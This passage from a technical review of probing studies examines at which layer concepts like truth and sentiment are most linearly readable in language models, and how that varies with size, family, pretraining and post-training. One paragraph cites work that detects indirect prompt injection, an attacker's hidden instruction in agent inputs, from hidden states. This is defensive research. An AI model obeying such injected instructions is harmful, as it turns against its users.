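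So Manek's results are not good evidence that larger models represent context earlier. The late peaks in the 1.5B and 3B models might still be real. To check, one could train a probe at each layer on texts like the test texts, using the same token throughout, and compare it with a simple word-count classifier. If both reached an AUROC of 0.75, that score would not require anything the model had computed.

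### Do very small models peak later?

Manek's late peaks might be part of a wider pattern if small models peak near the output. There is some evidence of late peaks in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, probed three versions for the type of task in a prompt: judging sentiment, adding numbers or answering a factual question. In standard GPT-2, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2 medium, it climbed sharply in the second half and approached 90% in the final layers.

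The smallest model, DistilGPT2, has only six layers and peaks at layers 5 and 6, so its peak is also late, although the paper describes these as middle layers. All three models therefore peak late, and the peak doesn't move with size within the study.

These curves are weak evidence. The prompts were synthetic, and the type of task is obvious from the words. The scores are also unstable. In a separate test of the final layer alone, GPT-2 medium averaged 73%, well below the nearly 90% from the layer sweep.

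Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no such pattern. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. The probes worked best at 9% of the depth in GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) and 59% in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). The best layer was at 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B, which are almost the same size.

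These depths look very inconsistent, but the probes were weak, with best AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, which left about 66 correct answers for training and testing the probe. When a probe is barely better than guessing, its curve can peak at almost any depth. Roy and colleagues' results therefore count against a general rule that small models peak late, but they don't show where a model's own errors are easiest to read.

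### Two peaks in the largest models

Some large models may have more than one peak. In informal experiments with short phrases, probe performance peaked twice in both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which each have 80 layers. The probes predicted how two things are related, or whether two pairs of things make a valid analogy. In the Llama model, they did best around layers 12 to 16 (a relative depth of about 0.15 to 0.20), got worse, and then did well again around layers 25 to 33 (about 0.31 to 0.41). The two peaks were clearer in the outputs of each layer's attention and feedforward parts than in the residual stream.

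A 28-layer Llama model with 3 billion parameters had only one peak on the same tests, at about 0.3 to 0.5 of its depth. The second peak may appear only in larger models, but DeepSeek-V2.5, with 236 billion parameters, didn't have two peaks either. It isn't a direct comparison, because DeepSeek-V2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

When about 100 words of filler followed the phrase and the probe read the end of the filler, the scores were best at around layer 35, close to the second peak. The first peak may come from interpreting the phrase and the second from combining it with the wider text, but nobody has tested this directly.

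Smaller models can also have two high-scoring regions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for tests of meaning, such as classifying sentences or judging how similar they are. In every model tested, scores rose up to the middle layers, dropped, and recovered near the top. The best scores were usually in the last few layers.

Comparing models by their best layer alone is risky when accuracy peaks at two depths. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.91 at a depth of 0.18 and 0.90 at a depth of 0.36. If a slightly larger model has 0.90 at the first depth and 0.91 at the second, its best layer has moved by 18% of the network's depth, although the two curves are almost identical. A jump in the best layer could come from a small change like this, so comparing the whole curves is a safer way to tell whether a concept has moved.

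### Do concepts become readable earlier?

Concepts could become readable earlier in larger models without the peak moving. Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models "grasp the concepts earlier and better". On tasks where accuracy improves a lot through the layers, the larger models in each family tended to reach their converging point, where accuracy stops changing much, at a smaller relative depth. The main exceptions were in the Qwen family, where the larger models converged later on Coinflip (tracking whether a coin is still heads up) and the converging point didn't shift consistently with size on IMDb movie reviews.

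The "better" part of the claim is well supported, since peak accuracy generally rose with model size. The "earlier" part is doubtful, partly because the paper's printed formula contains an error. The converging point, like the jumping point, also depends on how many layers a rise in accuracy is spread over, and larger models usually have more layers.

Suppose the accuracy of two models, one with 18 layers and one with 40, rises in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.9 over the first half of their depth. The 18-layer model gains 3.3 percentage points per layer over nine layers, and each gain is a relative increase of more than 3%. The 40-layer model gains 1.5 points per layer over twenty layers, and no gain is a relative increase of more than 2.5%. The curves are identical when plotted against relative depth, but the 40-layer model counts as stable from the start.

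A fixed accuracy threshold, like the 80% that Bhatia and colleagues used for calendar dates, also favours larger models. Suppose one model's accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 over the first half of its depth, and a better model's rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.95 over the same half. The first reaches 0.75 at a depth of 0.42 and the second at 0.28, even though both level off at the same depth. Measuring where each model has made 90% of its own total gain instead gives 0.45 for both.

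This bias may explain some of the earlier onset that Bhatia and colleagues found in larger models for older dates but not recent ones. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves for places and dates don't depend on a threshold, and they levelled off around the middle of both the 7B and the 70B Llama-2. Larger models quite possibly make some concepts readable earlier, but a convincing test would measure each model against its own maximum.

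### Does the last layer become a safer choice?

In Wu and Wei's sweep, error rose after the peak at every model size, so the last layer was never the best. But the difference in error between the last layer and the best layer fell from 0.084 in the 0.5B model to 0.018 in the 72B model. The decline isn't perfectly steady, with the biggest drops between 1.5B and 3B and between 7B and 14B, but it is much clearer than any movement of the peak.

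The gap between the last layer and the best one shrinks in larger models partly because they have less error to begin with. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error was about 0.26 for the 0.5B model and 0.06 for the 72B model. Using the last layer instead of the best one adds roughly 30% to the error in both. This estimate is rough because the added error was measured with probes trained on 100,000 labels, but it suggests that the gap shrinks in absolute terms and not as a proportion of the error. Someone who needs an AUROC of 0.9 might be able to ignore the gap in a large model. Choosing a better layer would still help someone who wants as few errors as possible, since it would remove about the same proportion of them as in a small model.

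There is no clear evidence that the choice of layer matters less in larger image models. Odonnat and colleagues compared sizes within four families of vision models on 18 datasets, measuring how much accuracy improved when they picked the best layer and the best point inside it. The gain did not differ significantly between sizes in any family, and the estimated effects were small. But each family had only a few sizes, so the test could easily have missed a modest decline.

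## Do model family and training move the peak?

The peak's depth seems to depend somewhat on model family and less on training. In three studies that applied one method to several families, Qwen models peaked later than Llama models, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of the network's depth. The cause is unknown, because families differ in many ways at once. The peak appears to settle near the middle of the network early in pretraining and stay there. Instruction tuning tends to make probes more accurate without moving the peak much, although one large model may be an exception.

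### Qwen models often peak later than Llama models

| Study | What the probes predict | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odonnat and colleagues, 1B to 12B | Labels in 24 text-classification tasks | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.7 |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | Truthfulness, sentiment and a set of trivia questions, averaged | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Aiersilan, 7B to 8B, linear probes | Correctness of a supplied answer or claim | 0.41–0.56, including Mistral | Not tested | 0.68–0.71 |

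*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found late peaks when detecting hallucinations in Qwen3. At one of its two token positions, the median best layer was at 0.68 of the depth in the 0.6B model, 0.69 in the 8B and 0.83 in the 32B. But the best layer varied with the type of question at least as much as it varies with family in the table. Across the same three models, the median was 0.58 for trivia, 0.69 for school maths problems and 0.83 for medical exam questions. Comparisons between families are therefore only fair if every model gets the same data.

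Qwen models don't always have the latest peak, even when families are compared on the same data. In Vicidomini's sweep of small models, a model from another family peaked latest.

The best layer can also differ widely between models that share a family name. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent's input contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material such as a web page. The best layer was 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, but 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B. The paper concludes that each model needs its own choice of layer.

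Yet Qwen3.5 models don't seem to peak early for every concept. Huq and colleagues tested the same 9B and 27B models on whether a set of documents answers a question, and don't list either model among those that peak early. An injected instruction may be recognizable from its wording alone, while comparing documents takes more steps.

### What could explain the difference?

The number of layers alone can't explain where the peak falls. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the LLaMA and Qwen models both have 32 layers, and the best layer was 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. But the curves are so flat that layer 14 would do almost as well as layer 18 in Qwen. In Aiersilan's study, the Qwen model has four fewer layers than the Llama model, yet it peaked at a later layer on all three benchmarks.

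Width is also an unlikely cause, because Wu and Wei found the peak at nearly the same depth in two sizes of Qwen2.5 that have the same number of layers but different widths.

Roy and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers and found a peak at 85% of its depth. They suggest instruction tuning as the reason, but didn't compare the model with its base version. Wu and Wei probed the base model for the truth of statements and found a peak at 68%, so Qwen can peak late without instruction tuning, though tuning might push the peak later still. The peak can also vary widely within a single family. Roy and colleagues found the best layer at 45% of depth in Pythia-160M, 0% in Pythia-410M, 47% in Pythia-1.4B and 25% in Pythia-6.9B, though they warn that the 0% may come from a fault in how they extracted the activations.

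That leaves training data, the tokenizer and many details of architecture, and no one seems to have separated their effects. Huq and colleagues offer four guesses about why probe accuracy in Granite-3.1-8B jumps up and down from layer to layer. The model multiplies the signals between layers by fixed constants, has more layers than most of the others they tested, randomly drops some attention weights during training, and shares parts of its attention between heads. Testing these guesses would require changing one feature at a time. Odonnat and colleagues similarly warn that the vision models they compare differ in architecture, training objective and data all at once.

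### Two layer sweeps over pretraining

Researchers can study how a model changes during pretraining if its developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Few have trained concept probes at every layer of these checkpoints.

Reblitz-Richardson did so for the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open 16-layer model, using a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each probe had to tell apart the two sentences of a pair. The table gives the step at which accuracy, averaged over all layers, first reached 0.70. It also gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words occur.

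| Probe | Example of the difference | Words alone | Step reaching 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

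The concepts became readable in exactly the order of how well single words predict their labels. This order may reflect how quickly the model learns to distinguish words, not how complex the concepts are.

Reblitz-Richardson measures depth by the peak, the onset (the first layer with an accuracy of at least 0.6) and the breadth (the share of layers at or above 0.6). For moral words, none of these is informative after about 4,000 training steps, because accuracy is then high at every layer. The 0.6 threshold is also low, since the untrained model already averaged 0.59.

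The curve for moral context does have a peak. Once the concept became readable, the best layer settled at 8 to 10 (counting from 0), a little past the middle. Reblitz-Richardson reports an accuracy of 0.858 at layer 7 at the end of pretraining, after nearly 30 times as much text. The difference could be a slight shift towards the input or noise.

The probe for moral context detected more than particular words. Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that decide the label with the other three. Accuracy rose from 0.55 in the untrained model to about 0.82 by training step 9,000, compared with about 0.60 for a classifier based on words alone.

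The results from the larger OLMo-3 7B are poor evidence that the peak moves during training. The best of its 32 layers for moral words was 0 before training, 19 around the middle of training and 10 at the end. But by mid-training many layers had an accuracy close to 1, and the best layer changed with the random seed used to train the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained on nested brackets, where two to four consecutive layers reached exactly 1.000.

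Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise a probe could tolerate, which might reveal differences between layers even when accuracy is the same at all of them. At step 36,000, probes on late layers of OLMo-2 1B tolerated about seven times as much noise as probes on early layers, but activations in late layers are also about eight times larger. After adjusting for activation size, the ratio was about two, which Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat as a real difference in robustness.

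An earlier paper, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), probed all 32 layers of Amber, an open 7B model, at 360 checkpoints spanning its pretraining. The probes predicted whether an answer is true and whether a statement is toxic, respects privacy, contains a stereotype, or has had the case of some letters changed. At each layer, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers, around the 18th. This description is too rough to rule out the peak drifting by a few layers, but it does rule out a steady move from one end of the network to the other.

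### Checkpoint studies that can't show movement

Most studies of checkpoints read a single layer or measure something other than a concept. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list of names paired with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, a probe at a fixed middle layer got better at reading the right task as pretraining went on. This could happen whether or not the peak moved. In a separate analysis of the 1.4B model, the gap between the best layer and the last one grew to 0.317 over training. The shape of the curve therefore changed, but the size of the gap doesn't show where the best layer was.

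Wu and Wei's probes for truth also improved during pretraining. With a million labels, probe error in OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. Each score comes from a layer chosen for that probe, and the scores don't show whether the best layer changed.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how widely activations spread across different directions, mostly in the last layer. *Layer by Layer* compares layers over Pythia's training, but it also uses general measures instead of concept probes. The middle layers changed most, while the earliest layers settled quickly. This would fit a peak that forms in the middle as training improves those layers, but the general shape of the activations can change without making any given concept easier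 to read.

### How a truth direction can form

These sweeps show when a concept becomes linearly readable but not why. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that tracking truth helps a model predict text, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

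They built a small model to test whether this could be enough. Each training sequence has a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct will be better at predicting the second. If there are very many possible attributes, the average prediction loss falls by

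−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is largest when ρ = 0.5.

The simplest version has one attention layer followed by a normalisation step. Let g(x) be the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) the subject whose correct attribute is y. After training, attention adds roughly this vector to the stream at y:

ζ = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

Here e is the embedding of a subject, u is the output vector for an attribute, and the α and β weights are positive. If y is correct, then g⁻¹(y) is x and g(x) is y, so the first two terms partly or fully cancel, and so do the last two. Nothing cancels if y is wrong, so the squared length of ζ is smaller for a true pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

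A linear probe can't read a vector's length directly, but normalisation divides the whole vector by its length. Vectors for true pairs are shorter, so any part that was the same in every sequence, such as the part that marks the token's position, becomes larger for true pairs, and a linear probe can read that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at y in this model.

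The model memorised which attribute belongs to which subject within a few training steps, then took much longer to learn to separate true from false. This order makes sense because separating true from false depends on the memorised facts.

The small model has only one layer, so it doesn't predict a peak depth. It does suggest that in a deeper network, this kind of truth signal should become readable only after the layers that recall the fact. There is some doubt about the proposed cause, because the model didn't need to see false statements together. The same structure appeared when every training sequence was true. However, when Ravfogel and colleagues also let the model learn where to attend, training on true sequences alone no longer produced that structure.

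### Does post-training move the peak?

Post-training does not seem to move the peak much, based on the cleanest comparison available. Huq and colleagues probed OLMo-2-1B after pretraining, after supervised tuning on example responses, after preference tuning, and in its final version. The four curves had nearly the same shape and peaked in a similar range of layers, while accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.78. They conclude that architecture matters more than the stage of post-training. But the four models also share the same pretraining, which could explain the stable peak equally well.

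The concept was readable at about the same depth in the base OLMo-2-1B model as in its three tuned versions, but in a different direction. Probes transferred well between the tuned versions but not between any of them and the base model, so an old probe may fail even when the best layer stays the same.

Some directions still work after tuning. Qian and colleagues took a truth direction from an Amber checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the version tuned for conversation. This raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction taken from AmberChat itself.

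Wu and Wei's results confirm that post-training can improve a probe. With a million labels, post-training lowered the probe error for truth from 0.111 to 0.096 in OLMo-3 7B and from 0.072 to 0.062 in the 32B model, and supervised tuning accounted for nearly all of the gain. The improvement may partly come from the token they read, which belongs to a chat template, because post-training gives a model much more exposure to such templates.

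*Do You Trust Me?* (2026) trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict how trustworthy a text seems. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, made the probes more accurate at some layers, but here too the signal stayed strongest at the same depth. The best probes on the original models were only 62% to 67% accurate, so a small shift would have been hard to detect.

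The apparent exception is OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which peaks early. Its developers started from a model already tuned for step-by-step reasoning, then tuned it for ordinary chat and for calling software functions. Huq and colleagues attribute the early peak to this training history, but they didn't test the base model, so the early peak could have been there before any tuning.

Other tuning might move the peak towards the output. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports late sentiment peaks in models trained to imitate a reasoning model, which may be an example, though its method makes those peaks uncertain. Odonnat and colleagues saw a clearer shift in a vision model after training it to output the same labels that their probes predicted. If language models behave similarly, tuning one to refuse harmful requests might move the peak for "this request is harmful" towards the output without moving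 the peak for latitude.

### An experiment that would settle it

Pythia is the best model family for testing how pretraining affects the peak. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. All sizes use the same tokenizer and are trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers could check the results in a second family, OLMo-2. Other collections have gaps. For example, Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3 has only one every 40,000 steps. Researchers should also verify the checkpoint files, since Ravulapalli and Chadha had to exclude Pythia-2.8B because of duplicate weights.

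The experiment would train a probe at every layer of about twenty checkpoints per model, always at the same token. It needs labels that don't quickly become too easy to predict, such as Wu and Wei's pairs of true and false statements, and a test set about as large as their 36,000 examples. Sentiment would be a useful second concept because small models may do badly on obscure facts. Repeating each probe with several random seeds would show how far the best layer moves by chance. If the curves keep rising but their centre of mass stays within that range, pretraining makes the concept more readable at about the same depth.

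Separating the effect of architecture from that of data would require training new models. The smallest such experiment would train one model for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. The peak should fall at the same depth in models that share an architecture if it depends on architecture, or in models that share a dataset if it depends on data. Giving all four models the same instruction tuning and repeating the sweep would then test the effect of post-training. Testing that effect in OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct would only require sweeping its base model and the versions between the two.

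Probing small models would take little compute. Reblitz-Richardson ran all the experiments on OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B in about six hours on a laptop. Most of the compute would go to training the four new models and running the largest existing ones.

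## Why does readability fall before the last layer?

The most likely reason is that the last layers turn the activations into a prediction of the next token, and training doesn't require them to keep other properties of the text in linear form. Readability falls for many concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, and it cites a 28-layer model in which probes for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Researchers have also linked the fall to compression in the middle layers and to changes in how many dimensions the activations use. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as models grow.

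### What can change with depth

As Alain and Bengio argued, depth can't add information about the text, although attention can move it to the token that a probe reads. If X is the text and Hₖ stands for the activations at every token position after layer k, then

I(X; Hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Hₖ)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A fall in readability could be a real loss, because the inequality allows a layer to cancel something that an earlier layer wrote. But readability can also fall when nothing is lost.

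For example, suppose the activation is (x, y), where each number is 1 or −1 and the four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can read y perfectly, but it can't read whether x and y match, because the two matching points are at opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates them from the other two. Now suppose a layer adds |x + y| − y, which a feedforward network can compute, to the second coordinate.

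| Before the layer | After the layer | Do x and y match? | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | Yes | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 2) | Yes | −1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | No | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | No | 1 |

After the layer, a probe can read the match by checking whether the second coordinate is above 1. But the two points with y = 1 are at opposite corners, so a linear probe for y can now reach only 75% accuracy, down from 100%. The four points are still distinct, so a nonlinear probe could read both labels at both layers.

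The survey describes a similar case in a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes at the fourth layer distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy, but they were much worse at distinguishing black from white. A stone's colour depends on whose it is and on which colour is to move, the same kind of combination as in the example.

A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so it has more room to keep several labels linearly readable. Later layers can still make a label harder to read by adding other information to the stream. Suppose the means of two classes are 2 units apart along the probe's direction, and everything else in the stream adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's AUROC is then Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. If later layers double the standard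 deviation but keep the means the same distance apart, AUROC drops to 0.76, unless the probe can find another direction with less interference.

Comparing linear and nonlinear probes helps separate these causes. Li and Subramani did this for a word's dictionary form, but few studies of truth or sentiment report the comparison at every layer.

### Turning towards the next token

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, but most middle layers could be deleted or swapped with little damage. They propose that models process text in four stages: the first layers join word fragments into words and names, the layers up to about the midpoint build features of the text, the second half converts these features into candidate next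 tokens, and the last few layers sharpen the prediction.

Lad and colleagues' evidence for the later stages comes from single neurons. Each neuron in a feedforward network writes a fixed vector into the stream. Multiplying this vector by the output head, the matrix that gives every possible next token a score, shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers. They call a neuron that strongly raises the scores of a few tokens a prediction neuron, and one that strongly lowers the scores of a few tokens a suppression neuron. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber them.

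The stages match the probe results only loosely. Lad and colleagues say that probe accuracy rises in the second stage, but they base this on earlier studies, including Gurnee and Tegmark's work on places and dates. They also warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages can overlap. Sentiment is often most readable near the midpoint, where the third stage begins. In Qwen2.5, truth is most readable at 64% to 80% of the depth, well after prediction neurons would have appeared if Qwen follows the same pattern. The model probably keeps processing the concept for several layers while it also converts what it has computed into a next-token prediction.

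If conversion causes the fall, a label that the next token will reveal should stay readable through the last layer. Kazei found that refusal was most readable at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, and Chu and colleagues found that the readability of coordinates peaked late when the prompt asked for them. A general decline in the quality of late activations would probably make these labels less readable too.

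Image models offer another test because they can be trained on very different tasks. *Layer by Layer* probed five of them for the content of photographs. In four, accuracy rose up to the last layers, but in AIM it peaked in the middle. AIM learns to predict an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text. The same study found that middle layers did better than the last one in Mamba, a language model that predicts the next token without using attention, so attention isn't needed for readability to fall.

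Still, the training task can't be the whole explanation. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and two of the image models, BEiT and MAE, similarly learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Yet accuracy in BEiT and MAE rises to the last layer, while BERT's middle layers also give higher accuracy than its last one. AIM is also only one model, and it may differ from the others in more than its training task.

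### Reading a layer through the output head

Some studies read middle layers without training a probe. They apply the model's own output head to the activations of an earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens:

p = softmax(norm(hₖ) · W)

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation step and output head, W, to the activations at layer k. To see whether the model favours "yes" over "no" at that layer, we compare the scores of those two tokens. This is equivalent to using a linear probe with the fixed direction w_yes − w_no, the difference between two columns of W. A trained probe can use a different direction at every layer. If layer 15 encodes the answer in a direction at right angles to w_yes − w_no, a trained probe could be near-perfect there while the logit lens is at chance.

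The logit lens therefore favours late layers, where the activations are already in the form that the output head needs. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared trained linear probes with the logit lens on the same multiple-choice science questions. The probes did best at 25% to 75% of the depth and then got worse. With the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. The probe results would lead us to choose a middle layer, and the logit lens results a late one.

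This probably explains why Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, report that factual knowledge is in the top layers of LLaMA 2 and that the last layer does best. Their "probing tasks" used no trained probes. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and counted it as right if the correct answer had the highest log-probability. Getting probabilities from a middle layer without training anything requires passing its activations through the output head. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the same three sizes of the model and could read places and dates about as well at half depth as later. The results are compatible if the facts are present by half depth but become available to the output head only near the end.

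The choice of method also undermines some of Chen and colleagues' other conclusions. They argue that early layers hold multilingual abilities, because accuracy fell with depth when they translated the correct answer into Thai or Chinese and left the question and wrong answers in English. But a late layer that has learned to predict likely text should favour an English answer to an English question, even if the model can process both languages. They also attribute logical reasoning to the lowest layers, but on that test the last layer of the 7B model chose the correct answer from four options 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

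### Compression in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* explains the strength of middle layers by compression: they discard noise and keep what matters. Its main measure is the entropy of a prompt. Put the prompt's token vectors at one layer in the rows of a matrix Z, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Then

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ

S is 0 if all the token vectors lie along one line and log r if they spread evenly over r directions. The study also measured curvature (how sharply the path from token to token turns) and invariance (how little the activations change when the text has small errors such as swapped letters).

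In Pythia-410M, entropy dips in the middle layers, and all the measures were associated with scores on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. But an association across the layers of one model is weak evidence of a cause, because almost anything that changes smoothly with depth will be associated with task scores. Comparing architectures also counts against compression as the explanation, since BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's curve is fairly flat, yet in both models the middle layers still beat the last one.

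Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the dip comes mostly from a single token. Many models put a special marker before the text, and in the middle layers its vector can become thousands of times longer than the other tokens' vectors. Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens, and the first vector has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1. The first vector's squared length is 1,000,000, and the squared lengths of the others add up to 100. At least 99.99% of the total then lies along one direction, so S is close to 0 whatever the other tokens contain. When the researchers stopped this vector from growing in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

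The marker comes before the text, and attention carries information only forwards, so the marker's vector contains nothing about the text. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has compressed the meaning of a sentence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the long vector helps. Attention heads that attend to it copy almost nothing, which limits mixing between tokens. That might explain why readability stops rising, but it does little to explain the later fall. The researchers place this compressed phase at 20% to 85% of the depth, which is wide enough to contain most probe peaks by chance. A better test would be to shorten the vector and see whether the probes get worse.

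*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports a drop in scores for meaning that conflicts more directly with the compression account, because it comes at 40% to 60% of the depth, where entropy reaches its minimum and starts to recover. In one experiment, the researchers tested whether a sentence was closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. When they averaged the activations of all tokens, scores often dipped in the middle layers. When they used only the last token, scores mostly stagnated or improved slowly there.

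The long first vector could explain part of this difference, because it would dominate an average over all tokens and make the averages for different texts similar. But one embedding model showed a similar dip even though its entropy hardly changed with depth, so the long vector can't explain everything.

In the same study, word identity becomes harder to read mid-network and then partly recovers. This is also evidence against the idea that meaning simply replaces wording in later layers. If it did, word identity would keep declining, and scores for meaning would be highest where word identity is weakest. The recovery more plausibly happens because the model is preparing to output words, so its activations move back towards a form that distinguishes them. Near the last layer, the next token matters more than the current one, and the current token becomes harder to identify again.

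### More dimensions in the middle, not fewer

Another measure, intrinsic dimension, seems to show the opposite of compression. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying among them. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when crumpled in three-dimensional space. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as its k-th. A distance ratio of 1.41 implies 2 dimensions, and 1.07 implies 10.

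In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the last token of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. The peak disappeared when the words were in random order.

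The two measures are compatible. Entropy measures how spread out the tokens of one prompt are, and a single long vector can dominate it, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different passages. The middle layers can therefore have low entropy within each prompt and still distinguish between prompts in more ways than other layers do.

Readability stops rising around the layers where dimension peaks. Linear probes for sentiment and toxicity, and nonlinear probes for grammar and meaning, reached their best accuracy within the peak and stayed near that level afterwards. The link is more convincing because in the fifth model, OPT-6.7B, dimension peaked much later, at about layers 17 to 23, and the probes levelled off later too. But the probes still worked in the later layers, after dimension had dropped again, so a fall in dimension doesn't by itself make a concept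 unreadable.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied protein and image models in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* and concluded that meaning is clearest after the first peak, where dimension reaches a low point. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly due to methods, since the earlier study averaged over tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours instead of training a probe.

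### What the second half of the network does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B for the earlier tokens of a maths problem and measured how much the model's processing of the later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for the prediction at their own token, so the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

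Layers in the first half have to leave information in a form that attention at later tokens can pick up. After it has been picked up, the information is of no further use at its original position unless it affects the prediction of the next token there, so its readability can fall. It can also stay readable, as release dates did in Modell's experiment. We would therefore expect a plateau or a gradual decline, which is what most of the curves for places, dates and sentiment show.

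Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine similarity means the layer erases some of what is in the stream, and a positive one means it strengthens what is there. Most layers in the first half erase, and the sign flips near the middle, so the second half is unlikely to work mainly by deleting earlier features. The results fit better with interference from information used for the prediction, though a single concept takes up so little of the stream that a model could delete it without changing the average similarity.

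Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located the flip in several sizes of Qwen2.5, so their results can be compared with Wu and Wei's truth probes. The ranges cover three kinds of text, from everyday situations to competition maths.

| Qwen2.5 size | Truth probe peak | Layers switch from erasing to strengthening | Logit lens gets close to the final prediction |
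|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.79–0.86 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.85–0.90 |
| 32B | 0.70 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.92–0.95 |

(The last column gives the depth at which the divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.)

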